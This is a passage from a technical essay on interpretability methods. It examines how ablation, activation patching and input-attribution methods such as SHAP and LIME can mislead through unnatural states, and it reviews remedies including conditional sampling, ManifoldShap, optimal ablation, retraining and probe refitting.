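The first kind of claim needs only correct code and a clear description of the intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the reported number as an average over a chosen population of tests, and the claim should not extend beyond that population. For example, zeroing a head on English sentences shows how the network responds to that zero on English sentences. Shah and colleagues made this kind of claim when they predicted the results of further ablations, so off-manifold states were part of what they were studying, not a flaw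 in their method.

Most claims about circuits concern natural inputs, and an unnatural state can mislead when testing them, but it does not always, even when the test requires one. Suppose the later layers simply compute $h_1$. Replacing head 1 in (1,1) gives the unnatural state (0,1), but the layers that read only $h_1$ receive the same 0 as in the natural state (0,0). Making the two heads disagree therefore shows which head the later layers use, without activating anything that is normally silent. The two-neuron network fails this check because a normally silent neuron becomes active.

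A successful edit is weaker evidence about natural inputs than it may seem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, labels work that edits a model separately from work that traces how its parts depend on each other. It notes that changing a group of features that are active together doesn't establish which one drives the others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Peter Hase and others that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit.

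When a component is removed permanently, the ablated state becomes the network's normal state, since the altered network runs that way on every input. Zeroing a head has the same effect as deleting it, because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation has the same effect as replacing the head with a stored constant. For the head that always adds 100, zero ablation shows that deleting it would damage the network, and mean ablation shows that a constant could replace it. These results conflict only if a researcher reads both as measures of how much information the head carries.

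*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* also mentions studies in which researchers removed many heads and layers from transformers with little loss. This doesn't show that those parts were unused because, as in the OR-gate case, removing either of two heads may have little effect even if removing both causes a large loss. Further training after the removal can also change the result by letting the remaining parts adapt, which an ablation of the original network doesn't measure.

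### What access to the internals adds

If both methods intervene, the case for trusting ablation more has to rest on what a researcher can learn from inside the network. In the two-head example, the weights alone could settle the question, since a neuron that reads only head 1 has a weight of zero for head 2. In a trained network, though, a later neuron usually has some connection to both heads, and other non-linear steps come between that neuron and the output. The weights can still rule out some routes and suggest which ones to test.

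A researcher can also monitor later neurons during the intervention and hold their activations fixed, as in the two-neuron example. But these advantages come from access to the model's internals, not from ablation itself. A bank that owns its loan model could run it on the impossible 30-year-old and check whether any neuron left its normal range. Neither an outside auditor who can only submit applications nor an interpretability researcher who sees only outputs could make that check.

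Using real donor activations is less of an advantage than it seems, because SHAP also takes its substitute values from real records. It helps more that a researcher can write a donor prompt that differs from the original in only one respect, as with the Colosseum and the Louvre, while an analyst with a fixed table of loan applicants has to use existing records. Because even a good donor activation can be inconsistent with the activations around it, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new kinds of prompt, and control patches of unrelated states.

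Impossible inputs are easier to recognize than impossible activations. A one-line program can check whether one input column equals the product of two others, but nobody has comparable rules for the residual stream, and distance from natural activations is an unreliable substitute.

Circuit tests also alter a network more than most single ablations do. Testing the John-and-Mary circuit means replacing most of the heads in GPT-2 small. SHAP also runs models with most features replaced, but it averages those runs with others that keep most features, while a circuit test relies entirely on the heavily altered network. Liu and Chen cite work by Vaidyanathan and others showing that patching estimates include interactions between changes, and that these interactions grow as the patched activations move further from the original ones. Evidence that exchanging one head between two similar prompts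 is safe therefore doesn't establish that replacing most of a network's heads is safe.

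## Do the remedies for inputs also work for activations?

Researchers have tried four main ways to keep unrealistic inputs from distorting an attribution, and each has a counterpart inside the network.

| Remedy | For inputs | For activations |
|---|---|---|
| Use a plausible replacement | Generative models of the data | Similar donor prompts, generative models of activations |
| Stay within the natural region | Discard unrealistic hybrids | Penalise unnatural states while searching for a subspace |
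| Tune a constant | Train a replacement for removed tokens | Train a replacement for a removed component |
| Retrain | Train on incomplete inputs | Train with ablation, or refit a probe after it |

All four remedies can be adapted to activations, but some are less useful there. This is because the network computes later activations from earlier ones, so activations depend on each other more strictly than input features do.

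### Plausible replacements for inputs

Conditional sampling requires knowing how the missing features vary given the kept ones. You can rarely read this directly from a table of data, since few records share the same values for, say, ten kept features. Frye and colleagues developed two ways to learn this distribution.

The generative estimator uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record. An extra network learns to predict those numbers from an incomplete record. To fill in missing values, the analyst samples a set of numbers from this network, decodes them into a full record and runs the model being explained on that record.

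Their surrogate estimator doesn't fill the gap at all. It is a network $g$ that learns to predict the model's output from the kept features $x_S$, with the missing ones set to −1, a value that never occurs in the data. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\big]$$

over records and coalitions. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional average, so a perfect surrogate would return exactly the value that conditional SHAP needs, and the original model would only ever run on real records.

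Frye and colleagues used the same squared error to compare the methods. The drug-use data has only ten yes/no features, so they could also compute the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. Marginal sampling exceeded this minimum by 0.0198, the generative estimator by 0.0100 and the surrogate by 0.0005. The surrogate was also the most accurate on three other datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative estimator. However, an analyst must train a new surrogate for every model but can reuse one generative estimator for many models of the same data.

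For text, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps that LIME would leave, keeping the unmasked words exactly. Each explanation uses 20 such texts. The model is instructed to choose words that preserve the classifier's label in half of them, and words that push the classifier towards a different label in the other half.

They tested the method on 150 sentences and compared its scores with the words human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The figures below give the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5. LLiMe is an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase the whole text freely.

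| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LLiMe's results suggest that fluent text is not enough to produce good explanations. A paraphrase changes many words at once, so the regression can't isolate each word's effect, and on sentiment LLiMe did worse than LIME, which uses broken sentences. LLiMe also failed to explain 86% of the toxic texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

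The gains over LIME are harder to interpret. LIME's scores for toxicity and grammar are so far below 0.5 that reversing its rankings would give 0.664 and 0.745, both better than LIME-LLM. LIME's deletions therefore gave some information about the marked words, and a problem with the sign of the scores might explain the gap just as well as broken text does. The test also measures agreement with people, not faithfulness to the classifier. A correct explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" would have scored badly on such a test.

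Filling a gap can also move credit to the wrong word. If the mask covers "rather" in "The film was rather dull" and the language model fills in "never", the classifier may change its answer, and the attribution method then credits "rather" with the change. Mihaila and colleagues report the related problem that fluent replacements spread importance over whole phrases.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) apply the same idea to images. Their method, LILI, hides superpixels by painting over them with LaMa, a network that continues the surrounding scene. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a vision network's internal features on two sets of images. Lower values mean more similar sets. LILI scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for LIME's flat patches of colour and 56.5 for an older inpainting version of LIME. But the comparison set was the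 original photographs, so leaving every photograph untouched would score about 0. The measure therefore can't show whether the inpainting removed anything.

In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but missed traces of them at the edges, and LaMa used these traces to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening the masks. With masks 3 pixels wider, LILI had a mean explanation score of −1.816, compared with −1.625 for LIME. Scores are lower, and better, when an explanation's important regions fit into a small crop that the classifier still recognises. The improvement is roughly equivalent to a crop 17% smaller with the same predicted probability. This gain is modest, since scores varied far more than that across the 100 images, and the time per explanation rose from about 4 seconds to 12.

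### Plausible replacements for activations

The closest counterpart for activations in common use is patching in activations from a closely matched prompt, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. In one standard task, for example, GPT-2 small must complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The replacement activations come from the same prompt with 1812 changed to 1801, which makes almost any ending valid.

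Li and Janson point out several drawbacks. Someone has to invent a suitable change for each task, the choice is subjective, and for general behaviours a good pair may not exist. The donor also shares most of its content with the original prompt, so its activations may still provide information that the ablation was supposed to remove. This resembles the problem with the rose hips, except that a researcher can't see this one by looking at the activation.

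A generative model of activations could in principle produce replacements without matched prompts. But a replacement that respects correlations with the rest of the network leaves much of the component untested. Let $V$ be the variance of a component's output, and let $R^2$ be the share of that variance that the other activations predict. If we draw a new output that is plausible given those activations, the average squared change is

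$$2V(1 - R^2).$$

If $R^2$ is 0.9, this is only a tenth of the change from resampling at random. The intervention therefore tests only the tenth of the component's variation that isn't shared.

The same formula holds for input features, and a loan applicant's age rarely determines every other field. The earlier residual stream, however, fully determines an attention head's output, so $R^2$ is 1 and the only perfectly plausible replacement is the original value. Li and Janson note that such deterministic relationships distinguish internal components from the input variables statisticians usually study. To change anything, a researcher must therefore choose which relationships to break. With a matched prompt, the one property that differs between the prompts determines that choice.

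The surrogate estimator also has a counterpart for activations, a network that predicts the model's output from some of its natural activations. This network is a probe, so it can't show whether later layers use those activations.

Another approach is to correct an edit after making it. Liu and Chen describe work by Luo and others, who trained a diffusion model on activations. Diffusion models learn to turn noisy examples into realistic ones. Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, and Luo and others use their model to move the steered activations back onto the natural manifold.

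Moving an edited state back to a natural one can undo the experiment or change it. Suppose two heads always agree, so that their natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a researcher changes (1, 1) to (0, 1). Moving this state back to (1, 1) cancels the edit, while moving it to (0, 0) changes the second head as well. Both results are natural, but neither isolates the first head. Liu and Chen add that the correction is based only on the state at the place where the researcher intervened, where distance was an unreliable guide in their tests.

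### Restricting evaluation to the manifold

An analyst can also keep marginal sampling and discard the hybrids that look unrealistic. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) do this in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big],$$

where $X_{\text{rest}}$ comes from marginal sampling and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region that counts as realistic. (The general definition also allows for causal links between features.) In practice, a classifier decides which hybrids belong to $\mathcal{Z}$. For the 30-year-old loan applicant, it would reject the draw with 36 years of employment and keep the other two. The attribution to employment would then fall from 0.14 to zero.

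Changing the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ cannot affect these values. The method also tends to give unused features less credit than conditional sampling does, because it doesn't favour the more common combinations among those it allows.

ManifoldShap's attributions can depend heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{Z}$, though. Suppose two binary features agree on 90% of inputs, both values are equally common, and the model outputs $x_1$. At (1,1), conditional sampling gives attributions of (0.3, 0.2). ManifoldShap gives (0.5, 0) if $\mathcal{Z}$ includes all four combinations of values. It gives (0.25, 0.25) if $\mathcal{Z}$ excludes the two combinations in which the features disagree, each of which makes up 5% of the data. Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger $\mathcal{Z}$ gives a more accurate causal account of the model but includes more inputs on which the model's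 behaviour may be unreliable.

One test of ManifoldShap used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended only on the first. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of 500 points, while conditional sampling did so for more than 30%. In a second test, the model also depended on the second feature, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. Marginal sampling ranked the second feature first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

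Another test used a classifier that relied only on race for realistic records of criminal defendants and on irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. With marginal and conditional sampling, an irrelevant column came first more often than race did.

These results are favourable partly because Taufiq and colleagues used the same estimated region to build the altered models and to run ManifoldShap, so the method avoided exactly the inputs on which the models misbehaved. An auditor wouldn't know that region's boundary. ManifoldShap also becomes impractical if hardly any hybrids are realistic, because the analyst then has few left to average.

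A researcher could discard unnatural patched states in the same way, but this would often leave nothing to study. In the earlier example of ten heads that always agree, replacing nine from separate donors gives a natural state only when all nine match the tenth. That happens once in 512 patches, and the patch then leaves every head as it was.

### Penalising unnatural states during the search

A researcher can also train DAS to prefer subspaces whose exchange produces natural states. Grant and colleagues do this with a counterfactual latent loss. Suppose an exchange should turn a singular subject into a plural one in the present tense. They collect natural activations from inputs with those properties, average them into a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the patched activation $\hat{h}$ for differing from it:

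$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

They add this, with an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS objective of producing the predicted output. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the success rate.

Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that penalises only differences within the learned subspaces and does not use the output. They tested it on a small network that sorted points on a noisy two-by-five grid into ten classes. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the new loss, and the success rate stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained with the new loss on one group of classes also transferred better to another group.

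The penalty reduces all departures from natural states, including harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues stress that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways. The small network they built by hand classifies the average of its natural A states as class B, so a penalty with that average as its target would pull patched states towards the wrong class. The target also depends on the hypothesis under test, because the hypothesis determines which inputs are treated as equivalent and averaged.

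During DAS training, Liu and Chen instead penalize exchanges that push activations in later layers off the natural manifold, even if the change looks ordinary at the intervention site. In GPT-2 with added pathways, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

The penalty failed when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, and the search still reported false successes through the added pathways. Training rewards DAS for changing the answer, and with the normal route unavailable, the reward for using an unnatural one may have outweighed the penalty. The result for ordinary DAS is encouraging, but it depends on the search having access to the genuine mechanism, which a researcher usually can't confirm in advance.

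### The least damaging constant

Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that does the least harm, which Li and Janson define as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f(x;\, c \leftarrow a),\, f(x)\big)\big],$$

where $c$ is the component and $L$ measures how far the altered output departs from the intact model's output. They start at the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. For the head that always adds 100, the optimal constant is 100 and the measured effect is zero.

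A random replacement that ignores the input can't have a smaller effect than the best constant, because its average loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

They used the method to test circuits in GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside the circuit with a constant. On the John-and-Mary task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, the loss was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The matched prompt used in counterfactual ablation carries some information about the input, while a constant carries none. The constant still gave a lower loss, probably because the matched prompt introduces false information, such as a competing name.

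Optimal ablation also made the known circuit for this task look better relative to the alternatives. Under the other ablations, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and about 85% less loss than the known circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since researchers had identified the known circuit through careful study. But the constants are trained on the task, and replacing a hundred heads means fitting thousands of numbers, so some of the improvement may come from constants that compensate for what the circuit lacks.

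They applied the same idea to inputs in causal tracing, giving the tokens that name the subject a trained constant instead of random noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% with noise. The higher peak is expected, because they trained the constant to maximise recovery. The average recovery for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the trained constant separates important layers from unimportant ones more clearly.

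A state that minimises the loss can still be unnatural. If a model outputs the value of the singular-or-plural switch, the best constant under squared error is 0, a value the switch never takes.

The best constant can even activate a hidden pathway. Suppose two heads always agree, both 0 or both 1 equally often, and the later layers compute

$$y = h_1 + \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1 - 1).$$

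On natural inputs both neurons output 0, so the whole answer comes from head 1. The table shows the effect of replacing head 1 with a constant.

| Constant for head 1 | Output when $h_2 = 0$ | Output when $h_2 = 1$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting head 1 to 2, a value it never takes, switches on both neurons, and together they pass on the value of head 2. The loss is zero, so head 1 seems unnecessary even though it normally supplies the entire answer. Gradient descent from the mean would stop at 0.5 here and avoid the mistake, so starting there gives some protection that the definition of optimal ablation doesn't provide. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method reduces false information but doesn't eliminate it.

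### Retraining the model

If incomplete inputs mislead a model because they are unfamiliar, one remedy is to train the model on them. ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark that Sara Hooker and others introduced in 2019, uses this remedy to compare attribution methods. It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, the fall is less likely to be caused by unfamiliar inputs.

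One objection to retraining is that it produces a different model from the one being explained. Suppose two features are identical and the original model uses only the first. If an analyst removes the first and retrains, the new model learns to use the second and loses no accuracy. This shows that the first feature carries no unique information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the original model doesn't depend on it.

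Hase and colleagues train the model on incomplete texts, which partly avoids this objection because the training can happen before anyone asks for an explanation. If a company deploys the resulting model, the explanations describe the model in use. The method can't explain a model already trained without incomplete texts, because the retrained version may use the evidence differently.

The counterpart for activations would be to train a network with ablations, so that ablated states occur during training. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, already does this on a small scale. But it usually affects scattered activations, so removing whole heads, or everything outside a proposed circuit, may still put the network in a state unlike those it was trained on. Training with large ablations would also tend to make the network store information in several places, so researchers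 would be studying a network that had been trained to tolerate ablation.

A researcher could also ablate a head and retrain the later layers. As in ROAR, this tests whether the model can do the task without the head, and the retrained layers may do so using information that the original layers didn't use.

### Refitting a probe after ablation

It is possible to retrain only the measuring instrument and leave the model alone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, does this to check a common experiment. A researcher trains a linear probe to read some quantity from a layer, removes the direction $w$ that the probe uses, and observes the model's accuracy:

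$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

Researchers often take a large drop in performance after an ablation to mean that the model needs the ablated quantity, and a negligible drop to mean that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the quantity from the layer.

Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The models included transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state, and the tasks included tracking the depth of nested brackets and whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. In one transformer, the probe's accuracy on bracket depth was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In a Mamba model, its accuracy on the odd-or-even task went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 training runs, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value after Jiang removed one direction.

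A layer with two copies of the same value shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is $(y, y)$ and the probe reads the first copy. The ablation leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The model fails if the later layers use the first copy and is unaffected if they use the second. Since $y$ is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the model could work without it.

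The experiment can still support the narrower claim that the later layers depended on the first copy, provided that the model fails after losing it and no unnatural state caused the failure. Jiang similarly describes the ablation as a test of whether the model is fragile to the loss of one direction. Refitting addresses a different weakness from the other remedies, because surviving copies can make a quantity seem less important than it is, whereas unnatural states can make a component seem more important than it is.

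To remove the quantity more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all these directions from the running model reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In a pretrained Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the whole subspace eliminated nearly all of it. The method can still miss information that only a non-linear probe could detect.

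The projection brings back the problem of unnatural states because it zeroes many directions at once. In the small models, the search could delete up to 100 of 128 dimensions. Jiang's random subspaces match the probe subspace in number of directions but not in how much of the activations' energy they carry, and most single probe directions carried tens of times as much as random ones. Deleting the probe subspace therefore probably moves the network further from its natural states than deleting a random one, which may cause some of the extra damage. Jiang also deleted random single directions with similar variance to the probe directions, and this had almost no effect. The same control for whole subspaces would help separate the effect of losing the quantity from the effect of a larger disturbance.
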